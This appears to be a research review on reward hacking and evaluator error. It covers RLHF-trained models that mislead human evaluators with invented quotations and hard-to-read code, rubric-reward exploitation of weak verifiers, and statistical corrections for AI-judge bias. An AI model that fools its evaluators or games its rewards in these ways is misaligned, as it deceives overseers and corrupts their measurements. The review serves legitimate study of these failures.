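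With 90,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the logarithm is 7.5, so moving the policy by more than 7.5 nats cannot raise the ceiling above 3.9σ. Ten times as much data would raise it to 4.4σ. In practice, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Beyond that budget, the formula gives only a flat ceiling and does not predict how far the gold score will fall if optimization continues.

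The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers. With the smallest proxy and clean labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for one based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0% and could not be distinguished from √(log M) for that proxy. For the larger proxies with clean labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better.

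The researchers found these peaks by using the gold model's scores to choose the best n. A developer who has only the proxy does not know where to stop and will usually do worse than the peak.

Aouad and colleagues also tested noisy labels by drawing labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, which changed 33.6% of them. The same law still fitted, but it explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation, compared with 97.0% to 99.2% for clean labels. This removes one worry raised by AlpacaFarm, at least for how the peak grows with data. However, the noise came from the gold model's own uncertainty, which may not resemble the disagreements and mistakes of real raters. Aouad and colleagues used no human labels and did not train a policy, and they leave both to future work.

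## Human evaluators checked against known answers

A synthetic experiment cannot show whether a gold reward model's own errors grow during optimisation, because it treats that model's score as the truth. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human evaluators instead and measured how much their errors grew after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They chose tasks whose correct answers they knew, asked people who did not have the answers to judge a model's work before and after training, and compared the verdicts with the truth. The training reward is the proxy, the evaluators' approval is the reference measure, and correctness is the target, so the residual error is approval minus correctness.

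### The tasks and the time limits

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each question has four options, and the researchers kept only the correct one and the most popular wrong one. Three to five people had earlier settled the correct answer with no time limit. The model picks one of the two options and writes an argument for it.

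The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic coding problems. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues hired 35 evaluators through the freelance marketplace Upwork. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes to read the passage, the two options and the model's argument and decide which option was right. For the programs, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could write their own tests and run the code. The researchers had started with 45 people for the reading questions and 20 for the programs, and dropped those who did badly in a practice round, for instance by agreeing blindly with the model. A correct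 verdict paid $3 instead of $1.50 on a reading question, and up to $9 on a program.

Evaluators rated their confidence that an output was correct at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and any rating above 50% counted as approval. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training, and no evaluator saw the same question twice. Each collection supplied 250 questions, and the human work took 150 hours in all.

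### The rewards used in training

Both starting models had 7 billion parameters, and both had first learned to imitate good examples of the task. Reinforcement learning then optimised them against one of three rewards, none of which used the evaluators' verdicts in the final test:

- **Task-specific reward, reading questions.** A reward model trained on 8,525 examples to predict people's verdicts on an answer and its argument. The people who gave those verdicts had no time limit.
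- **General reward, reading questions.** A reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt and pick the better of two chatbots' answers.
- **Programming reward.** Too few human verdicts existed to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

The programming reward, which is based on easy tests, resembles how the evaluators judged programs. In a pilot, they mostly ran simple tests of their own, 2.4 per program on average. The reward's correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between evaluators. Correctness on the full set of tests predicted the verdicts less well, with a correlation of 0.49.

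### Changes in approval and error

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | close to none | close to none | close to none |
| Evaluator error | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

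Training raised approval by 6 to 14 points, but almost none of that gain carried over to correctness. Nearly all of it was growth in the residual error, which someone with only the approval figures would mistake for improvement in the model.

Evaluator error is the share of all verdicts that were wrong, in either direction. After training with the task-specific reward, it was 58.5% on questions with two options, higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

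The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that a change in the difficulty of the questions could not cause the rise. The reading questions had only two options, so a model that was wrong both times picked the same option both times, and only its argument changed. With the new arguments, evaluators accepted about 24 more wrong answers in every hundred.

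The sample contained 200 questions that both versions of the model got right or both got wrong, balanced between right and wrong, so each false positive rate comes from roughly 100 questions. If each question had one verdict per model, the margin of error on the rise is about plus or minus 13 points. The rises of 18 to 24 points are larger than that, but their sizes are only rough estimates.

With the task-specific reward, the false positive rate rose by 24 points but approval rose by only 6. If about half of the outputs are wrong, the extra false positives alone should have added 12 points to approval, so the evaluators must also have approved fewer of the correct answers, by about 10 points. These extra rejections partly cancelled the extra acceptances, which is why residual error grew by only 6 points while evaluator error grew by 15.6. A severity figure based on average approval can miss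 most of the damage to the evaluators' judgement.

### How the outputs misled people

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss because it cited irrelevant evidence or switched from defending one option to defending the other. Training made its arguments consistent and its invented quotations and statistics more convincing.

The trained programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators relied more on running tests. In one example, the original program passed 58.3% of the official tests and the trained one passed 26.8%. Evaluators spotted the fault in the original almost at once but accepted the trained program, because it passed every test they wrote.

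The evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training), so reduced effort does not explain the result. A few gullible evaluators do not explain it either, because error rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% on programming, though only ten people evaluated programs.

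Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward and tested them on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose while approval rose slightly or fell, so approval understated the models' progress. On the reading questions, the reward did not improve the explanations, so evaluators often chose "unsure", which did not count as approval. The false positive rate grew much less than with the flawed rewards, which makes it likely that those rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the earlier rise in false positives.

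### Correcting for evaluator error

Evaluators who make mistakes can still be useful if the rates of their mistakes are known. Of the correct outputs, they approve a share called the true positive rate, and of the wrong ones, a share equal to the false positive rate. Overall approval is the average of these two rates, weighted by how many outputs are correct and how many are wrong. Solving for the share that is correct gives

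true rate = (approval − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges. They estimate the two rates on a calibration set, where each output has both a verdict and a known true label. They use those rates to correct the verdicts on new outputs.

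The table follows a made-up case in which training raises the false positive rate and changes nothing else.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are correct | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 60% |
| Approval | 60% | 70% |
| Estimate with the old calibration | 50% | 75% |
| Estimate with a new calibration | 50% | 50% |

Before training, the correction works: (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) is 50%. After training, the old rates turn 70% approval into (70 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 75%. Approval alone suggested an improvement of 10 points, and the corrected figure suggests 25, when there was none. In general, the false improvement is

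share of outputs that are wrong × rise in false positive rate / (old true positive rate − old false positive rate)

which here is 0.5 × 20 / 40, or 25 points. The division that makes the correction work also magnifies the error when the rates have changed. A cruder method, which subtracts the average overstatement found during calibration, does less harm. It takes 10 points off the 70 and gives 60%.

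The correction assumes that evaluators' error rates on correct outputs and on wrong outputs are the same in the calibration set and the new data. Lee and colleagues show that, under this assumption, the correction stays unbiased even if the share of correct outputs changes, an advantage over several rival methods. They defend the assumption by pointing out that the same judge evaluates both sets with the same instructions. Optimisation still breaks it, because it changes which wrong outputs the judge sees. A larger share of them are persuasive rather than clumsy, so the judge's error rate on wrong outputs rises even though the judge has not changed.

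The real figures are worse than the made-up ones. When half of the outputs are correct, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate equals 100% minus twice the error rate. On the reading questions with the general reward, that difference fell from about 18 points to about 4. At 4 points, a one-point mistake in the approval rate shifts the corrected estimate by 25 points. With the task-specific reward, the difference fell from about 14 points to about −17, which means that evaluators approved wrong answers more often than right ones. Lee and colleagues' correction requires a positive difference, so it cannot be used there.

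A judge's accuracy can differ enough between two models to reverse their ranking, even when neither was optimised against the judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 points ahead. An AI judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with one shared calibration put it 33 points behind (95% interval: 49 to 19 points behind). The judge was much better at telling Qwen's right answers from its wrong ones than Gemma's. Calibrating the same formula separately for each model removed the confident mistake, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model separately, and weakening the claim when they differ.

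In training, this means calibrating again on the final model's outputs, which takes many labels. In the made-up case, estimating correctness to within 5 points takes about 1,900 calibration outputs before training and about 7,700 after it, even with unlimited verdicts on everything else. Checking about 380 outputs directly against known answers gives the same precision without any evaluators. The correction saves labels only when evaluators are very good, and Lee and colleagues found that none of the seven AI judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was good enough.

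They also had to treat people's preferences as the truth to calibrate those judges. If the people who supply those preferences are in the same position as the three-minute readers, the calibration will include their mistakes.

### Hurried evaluators

The evaluators were freelancers with only three minutes, so their results may not apply to professional evaluation. Few people can read 5,000 tokens in that time, let alone check an argument against them. The people who settled the official answers had no time limit, so readers can evidently find the right option given long enough. But those people did not face a persuasive argument for the wrong option, so their success does not show that more time would have protected the evaluators from one.

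Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the skill of their evaluators, and that more or less capable ones might change the conclusions. They respond that much of the feedback companies rely on is worse, often coming from untrained, anonymous users who spend perhaps a minute on a comparison, while the evaluators in the experiment had passed a screening and had money at stake. This is a good answer when deciding how far to trust crowd ratings, and the same doubt about ratings extends to those from users of a live product. The answer is weaker for expert review, where people take longer, though experts also disagree with one another.

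The time limit was the same before and after training, so it cannot by itself explain why error rose. It probably affected how much error rose, since a reader with an hour could look up a quotation and discover that it was invented. These data do not show how much error would rise with a thirty-minute limit, and the false positive rates of 65% and 70% should not be quoted as properties of human evaluators in general.

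Some kinds of help from AI might make up for part of the missing time. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) had people judge AI answers with different kinds of explanation. People accepted many wrong answers when the explanation argued only for the answer, and the fewest when it gave both the answer's merits and its faults. The study measured false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which differs from the false positive rate. In the made-up case above, the false positive rate rises from 40% to 60%, while false trust rises from 33% (20 wrong among 60 accepted) to 43% (30 among 70). The models in the study were not trained against these evaluators, so it doesn't show whether balanced explanations would still help once a model had learned to write persuasive ones. Wen and colleagues note that most earlier work on AI assistance did not test it on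 subtle, misleading errors.

### Faults in the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) raise a more damaging objection. They went through the code and found that neither reward model saw the passage when it scored an answer. Each had only the question, the options and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model being trained saw a passage cut to about 480 tokens. When they asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough to settle the question, it answered no for 86% to 88% of them.

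This changes how to interpret the finding that correctness did not improve. Correctness was about 52% before training and 50% after, roughly what guessing between two options would give. A model that isn't given the relevant text can do little but guess. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models chose the same letter about 98% of the time. The control run that rewarded correctness fits this explanation less well, because correctness rose. If that run used the same shortened passages, the model had at least some room to improve.

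The critics then repaired the setup for the general reward. They gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering instead of after. Reward and correctness now rose together, and correctness passed 70%.

They attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text, but one of their own runs does not support this. When they used the newer model and the new prompts but cut the passages again, correctness stayed near chance, but the pattern of rising reward and falling correctness still disappeared. Changing the model or the prompts was therefore enough to remove it. Their test is also narrower than the original claim, because a model whose reward rises while its correctness stays flat would pass it and could still be getting better at misleading people.

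According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that the flaws were part of the design. They argued that real evaluators often lack the time or information to check an answer, and that a reward model without the passage imitates them. This accurately describes some human feedback, but the original paper did not mention the missing passages and presented its training as standard practice. Readers would have taken the result as evidence about ordinary training, when it is evidence about training in which neither the model nor anyone else could check the facts.

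The critics acknowledge that they did not repeat the human evaluation, rerun the task-specific reward, or retrain a model on the programming setup. They did inspect that setup, and found that it cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. The programming result is the more credible one for now because its reward used real tests, though only two easy ones.

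The human measurements still hold despite this. People accepted far more of the trained model's wrong outputs, whatever made the model produce them, so the error of a human reference measure can grow a great deal during optimisation. The repaired run suggests that this error doesn't have to grow much when the reward can detect the truth and the model can find it, but nobody measured human approval in that run.

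### Tasks without known answers

The method works only on tasks with known answers, where developers least need human approval because they can train on the answers or at least count how many the model gets right. They rely on evaluators for advice, essays, research and plans, where they have no answers to check the evaluators' verdicts against.

Applying a false positive rate to such tasks assumes that evaluators make mistakes on them at the same rate. Optimisation changed the rate between two versions of one model on the same set of questions, so there is little reason to expect it to stay the same between a reading test and legal advice. Open-ended work may be harder to judge, which would raise the rate. But evaluators of real work may have days instead of minutes, and may see the consequences of a bad answer, which could lower it.

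Known answers are not perfect either. A program can pass 34 tests and still be wrong, and the official answer to a reading question is what a few careful people agreed on. Developers also want more than correctness, since a correct program can be slow or impossible to maintain. This kind of experiment can measure only evaluators' errors about correctness.

A developer could mix problems with known answers into the real work and track the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept as training proceeds. A rise in that share would be a good reason to stop trusting evaluators' approval on the other problems. A steady share would be weaker evidence that their approval can be trusted, because the model may have learned to be persuasive only on problems where nobody can check the answer.

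## Rubric-trained models checked by a panel of AI judges

A *rubric* lists what a good answer to one prompt should contain, with a weight for each criterion. People can write one even when a question has no answer key. A language model can then check answers against the rubric to produce a reward, which lets developers train models on advice and explanations as well as on mathematics and code. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models this way at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and used a panel of three other models to measure how much of the improvement was real.

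### The rubric as a reward

During training, one model, the *verifier*, reads each answer and decides which criteria it meets. The reward is

reward = (weight of desirable criteria judged met + weight of undesirable criteria judged absent) / total weight

where every weight counts as a positive number. Suppose a rubric has three desirable criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the verifier credits the ones worth 5 and 2. The reward is 0.7. If the answer does not really meet the criterion worth 2, the reward should have been 0.5.

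Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. In each field they did one run with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B. The strong verifier costs substantially more to run, which is partly why developers still use weak ones.

The panel consisted of GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Pro from Google and Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic. They used the same rubrics and instructions as the verifier but had no influence on training. The verifier's reward is therefore the proxy, and the panel's scores are the reference measure.

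### The exploitation rate

A verifier's reward can rise because answers meet more criteria or because the verifier wrongly credits more of them. To tell these apart, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart on 300 test prompts. They looked only at criteria that the verifier credited at the later checkpoint but not at the earlier one:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

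If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 200, and all three judges reject criteria with a total weight of 78, the rate is 39%. A criterion counts as exploited only if all three judges reject it, so switching to a majority vote could raise the rate but not lower it.

The paper also calls its rates lower bounds on the true rate of incorrect credits. They are not necessarily lower bounds, because all three judges can reject a criterion that the answer meets. Suppose the judges reject 65 of 100 newly credited criteria of equal weight, and a careful expert finds that the answers met 15 of those 65 and failed 5 of the other 35. The true rate is then 55%, which is below the 65% that the paper would call a lower bound.

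### Results with weak and strong verifiers

| | Weak, medical | Weak, science | Strong, medical | Strong, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel's majority, before training | 82.9% | 75.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Wrong credits as a share of all verdicts, before training | 10.3% | 19.8% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% | 15–21% | 19–28% |

With the weak verifier, the exploitation rate climbed while the reward kept rising and the panel's score levelled off. The reward and the panel's score stayed close together with the strong verifier, and the exploitation rate showed no upward trend. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the panel gave the larger models higher scores.

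The exploitation rate describes only the latest credits, so it can rise simply because genuine improvements run out. If one interval brings 39 wrong credits and 61 correct ones, and a later interval brings 39 wrong and 21 correct, the rate goes from 39% to 65% with no increase in wrong credits. The number of wrong credits probably did grow, since Mahmoud and colleagues describe training as producing more errors of the same kinds, but this can't be inferred from the rate alone. A rate of 65% also doesn't mean that 65% of the answers were bad, or that training had made the model worse. In the weak medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to a peak of 0.379 and was still 0.360 at step 450.

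They also used AI models to describe 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit and classify them by cause. In 36% of cases, the verifier credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as naming two symptoms when the rubric required three. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

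Mahmoud and colleagues also checked the medical runs against an outside benchmark, HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. With the weak verifier, the model's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper's text says the model lost 25% of its gain, but the loss calculated from these scores is about 20%. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. These results support the finding that the run with the weak verifier peaked partway through. But GPT-4.1 did the grading, so the check replaced one AI judge with another and still measured quality with rubrics.

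### Agreement with human experts

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field as met or not met. They measured agreement using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that combines how many of the "met" and "not met" criteria a judge identifies with how often each verdict is correct. The three panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. Unanimous rejection, which the exploitation rate uses, scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science. The researchers consider this agreement similar to that between human experts on comparable tasks.

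The strong verifier scored 80.2 and 80.1 on the same test, so it matched the experts about as well as the panel did. When the panel rejects a criterion that the strong verifier credited, these data give little reason to trust the panel over the verifier. Some of the 15% to 28% exploitation measured under the strong verifier could therefore be due to the panel's mistakes. The panel's disagreements with the weak verifier are stronger evidence of exploitation, because that verifier scored only 76.3 and 74.5.

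The experts had graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from the models trained in the study. Their labels show that the panel can apply a rubric reasonably well to ordinary answers, but not how often it errs on answers from models trained to satisfy a verifier.

### Errors that judges share

Choosing judges from three companies would help most if their errors were independent. Suppose each judge wrongly rejects 10% of the criteria that an answer meets. If the errors are independent, all three reject such a criterion 0.1% of the time. If the judges always err together, all three reject it 10% of the time, and the exploitation rate counts every such error.

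Suppose each judge also wrongly accepts 10% of the criteria that an answer does not meet. If the judges' errors are independent, the exploitation rate misses 27% of these unmet criteria, because at least one judge accepts them. If the errors are fully shared, it misses only 10%. Shared errors therefore make unanimous rejection less conservative, because it misses fewer real failures and includes more false ones.

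Current models do share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pairs of answers and checked which answer each model picked against trusted labels. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A standard formula converts this correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

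effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

For three judges and a correlation of 0.56, this gives 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4.

The estimated correlation is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.68, because judges this accurate made only about 30 errors each. Wrong labels could also inflate it, since three judges who correctly reject a mislabelled answer appear to make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the result for a panel of ten weaker judges. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of pairs, so a few bad labels affected their result less than they would for judges who are wrong on 8%.

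An effective number of 1.4 describes how much averaging reduces random error, not how accurate the panel is. Adding weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok. Hossain and colleagues also reversed labels where one group of judges tended to fail together. The effective number rose while the majority's decisions got worse, so a low correlation is not enough to make a panel trustworthy.

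*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested unanimity more directly. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and their answers were compared with the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. They agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of these items are ambiguous, so disagreeing with the human majority is not always a mistake. However, even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

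Using models from different companies barely helped. The average error correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the three most strongly correlated pairs all combined models from different families. Grading with medical rubrics is a different task, so we can't assume Kohli's 9.1% applies there. But Kohli's results do make agreement among three companies' models weak evidence that the Scale AI panel was right.

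### The same judges without the rubric

A panel that applies the rubric perfectly can still miss a failure that the rubric doesn't cover. To look for such failures, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the base model's answers with those of the medical model trained from it using the strong verifier. The three panel models judged the answers with and without the rubric. Without it, they rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall, and saw each pair of answers in both orders.

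Majority votes produced a winner under both methods on 432 of 500 prompts. With the rubric, the judges favoured the trained model on 373 of these (86%). Without it, they favoured the base model on 355 (82%). On 304 prompts, the rubric alone reversed the result. (The paper's text gives slightly different overall shares, 85.8% and 78.4%.)

| Rating without the rubric, 1 to 7 | Base model | Trained model | Change |
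|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics probably explain this. About 90% of their weight rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, and less than 9% rewards it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing facts that an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong, bloated or off the point. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of "contains" criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoids" criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this pattern is a correlation. They did not retrain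 with a more balanced rubric to see whether the problem went away.

Comparing the verifier with the panel could not have revealed this failure, because both used the same rubric. The strong verifier's small gap accurately measured errors in applying the rubric, but it did not measure errors in the rubric itself.

The judges without a rubric were not neutral either, so their scores do not establish that training harmed the model. Their instructions were to treat conciseness as one of five qualities, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness also depends on the number of errors, not their share. An answer with 2 false claims out of 20 should get about 5, while an answer with 5 out of 50 should get 1, although 10% of the claims are false in both. In Mahmoud and colleagues' analysis, answers that met more "contains"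 criteria tended to include more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them.

The trained model improved substantially according to the rubric but got worse by about a point out of seven according to the overall ratings. A doctor who wants nothing left out might agree with the rubric, but a patient who has to read the answer might not. No doctors or patients compared the two models' answers, so the study doesn't show which reference is closer to what people want.

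The ratings without a rubric do show that the stronger verifier reduced the loss in overall quality but did not remove it. According to GPT-5.4, medical quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, quality fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### A signal from the model's own probabilities

Calling three large models for every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the *self-internalization gap*, which requires only the model in training. At each checkpoint, they place the rubric in the model's instructions and generate ten answers to each prompt. They then calculate the probability that the model assigns to those answers with the rubric and without it:

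gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

The gap is normally negative because the model wrote the answers with the rubric in its instructions. If the averages are −0.62 without the rubric and −0.50 with it, the gap is −0.12. The gap moves towards zero as the model's ordinary answers come to resemble those it writes with the rubric. The gap with its sign reversed estimates the KL divergence per token between answering with the rubric and answering without it.

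In each of the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score across checkpoints was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. The weak verifier's reward kept rising almost to the end, so it gave no sign of when to stop. This is good evidence that the gap can replace the panel for choosing a checkpoint, although the choice made little difference to the panel score. In the weak medical runs with the three model sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% in panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the verifier's peak.

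A gap can also close because the answers written with the rubric get worse. Mahmoud and colleagues checked for this in the weak runs and found that the panel's scores for those answers stayed high. In medicine, the scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.83, about twice the trained model's scores when it did not see the rubric.

The correlation does not validate the gap as a measure of quality, because the gap and the panel's score both depend on the rubric. In the strong medical run, the gap kept closing until the end of training, but judges without the rubric rated the final model below the base model. A high correlation within one run is also fairly easy to get when both curves climb and then flatten, and the researchers did only one run per configuration. Finally, correlation ignores units, so a gap of −0.05 does not translate into a number of points on the panel's scale. The gap can therefore help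 decide when to stop training, but it cannot measure how severe the failure is.

### Four measures in a study of images

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, show how much depends on the measure. They trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. A single larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the results. They report four measures:

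- *Reward hacking rate*: the share of the trained model's outputs that the judge labels as hacking, for example because they refuse a harmless question.
- *Newly rewarded failure rate*: the same share, but only among prompts where the training reward scores the trained model's output above the starting model's.
- *Reward–oracle gap*: the average change in the judge's rating, from 0 to 10, between the starting model's output and the trained model's.
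- *Worse rate*: the share of prompts on which that rating fell.

The reward–oracle gap is the change in the reference measure from the starting model to the trained one and, despite its name, doesn't include reward scores. A negative value means that the judge rated the trained model lower than the starting one.

The newly rewarded failure rate is the most similar to the exploitation rate, because both measure how often the reference rejects what the proxy has just rewarded. The exploitation rate does this for single criteria between neighbouring checkpoints, while the newly rewarded failure rate compares whole outputs with the starting model's. Yao and colleagues found that the newly rewarded failure rate exceeded the overall hacking rate in several settings, and concluded that training actively creates failures. But the comparison shows only that the reward gains were concentrated on outputs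 labelled as hacking. It does not check whether the starting model's output to the same prompt would also have been labelled as hacking, so some of these failures may have existed before training and now score higher.

The table compares two training rewards. The outcome-only reward depends mainly on whether the model refused or answered. The answer-aware reward adds points for using the same words as a reference answer.

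| Model size and reward | Reward hacking rate | Reward–oracle gap | Worse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion, outcome-only | 18.3% | −0.64 | 54.9% |
| 2 billion, answer-aware | 25.5% | +0.21 | 40.0% |
| 4 billion, answer-aware | 16.6% | +0.48 | 35.3% |
| 8 billion, answer-aware | 14.5% | +0.01 | 41.7% |
| 32 billion, answer-aware | 11.9% | +0.22 | 26.4% |

The largest model trained with the outcome-only reward had a lower hacking rate than the smallest model trained with the answer-aware reward, but it did much worse on the other two measures. These results can both be right because the hacking rate has no baseline, while the other two measures compare each model with its own starting point. A large model can start with few failures and still get worse in training. The averages also hide losses on individual prompts. The 8-billion-parameter model's average rating hardly changed, but its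 rating fell on 41.7% of prompts.

All of these figures depend on one judge from the same model family as the models it judged, and Yao and colleagues did not check its judgments against those of people. The answer-aware reward gave credit for using words from the reference answers, and the judge also saw those answers, which could make that reward look better than it is. For a separate chart-reading task, the researchers put the judge into the reward, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. If the same judge also did the final scoring, as the study's general setup implies, it was not an independent reference for that result.

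### Correcting a judge with a small human-graded sample

Neither study had people grade the trained models' outputs. Grading all of them would be too expensive, but a random sample is enough to estimate how far a judge's average is off. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method, *prediction-powered inference*, in 2023. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give its form for AI judges:

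corrected estimate = judge's average on the ungraded outputs − (judge's average on the graded sample − people's average on the graded sample)

Suppose a panel credits 70% of a model's outputs. In a separate sample of 200 outputs from the same model, the panel credits 72% and people credit 60%. The panel overstates by 12 points on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 12 = 58%. This is lower than the 60% from people because the panel's rate was 2 points higher on the sample than on the other outputs, which suggests that the sample happened to be slightly better than average.

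The correction removes the panel's average bias, but its precision depends mostly on the human sample. Suppose there are 5,000 ungraded outputs and the panel disagrees with people on 20% of the 200 human-graded outputs, wrongly crediting 16% and wrongly rejecting 4%. Chen and colleagues' variance formula then gives a margin of error of about 6.1 points, only slightly below the 6.8 points from using the human grades alone. If the panel disagreed on only 12%, always by wrongly crediting, the margin would be 4.7 points. A refined version of the correction gives less weight to an unreliable judge. In the 20% case, it would give an estimate of 58.8% with a margin of about 5.6 points.

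As with the Rogan–Gladen correction, the sample that people grade must come from the optimised model. If people had graded only the base model's outputs, they might have credited 46% where the panel credited 50%. Subtracting that 4-point overstatement from the optimised model's 70% would give 66%, which is 8 points too high. Using the same prompts for both models would not help, because the panel's bias depends on the answers.

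Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested whether a correction learned on one model carries over to others, using 4,961 prompts and five versions of a chatbot. A correction learned on the base version worked for a near-copy, a stronger model and a version with a different prompt. For a version designed to be unhelpful, the corrected scores were too high by 0.31, on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1. The "true" scores came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that a correction can fail to carry over, but it doesn't show how large the error would be against human grades. They recommend grading a small sample from every new version and testing whether the average error is still zero. If it is not, developers should recalibrate or report no absolute score.

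Prediction-powered inference is more sensitive to an old sample than the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Lee and colleagues showed tolerates a change in the share of correct outputs. Suppose a judge approves 80% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones, both before and after training. If half of the outputs in the old sample were correct, the judge overstated the share by 10 points. If only 30% of the new outputs are correct, the judge approves 52%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the old 10 points and gives 42%, while Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 30%. Using a fresh random sample from the optimised model avoids this error, and Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is then the more precise of the two in large samples.

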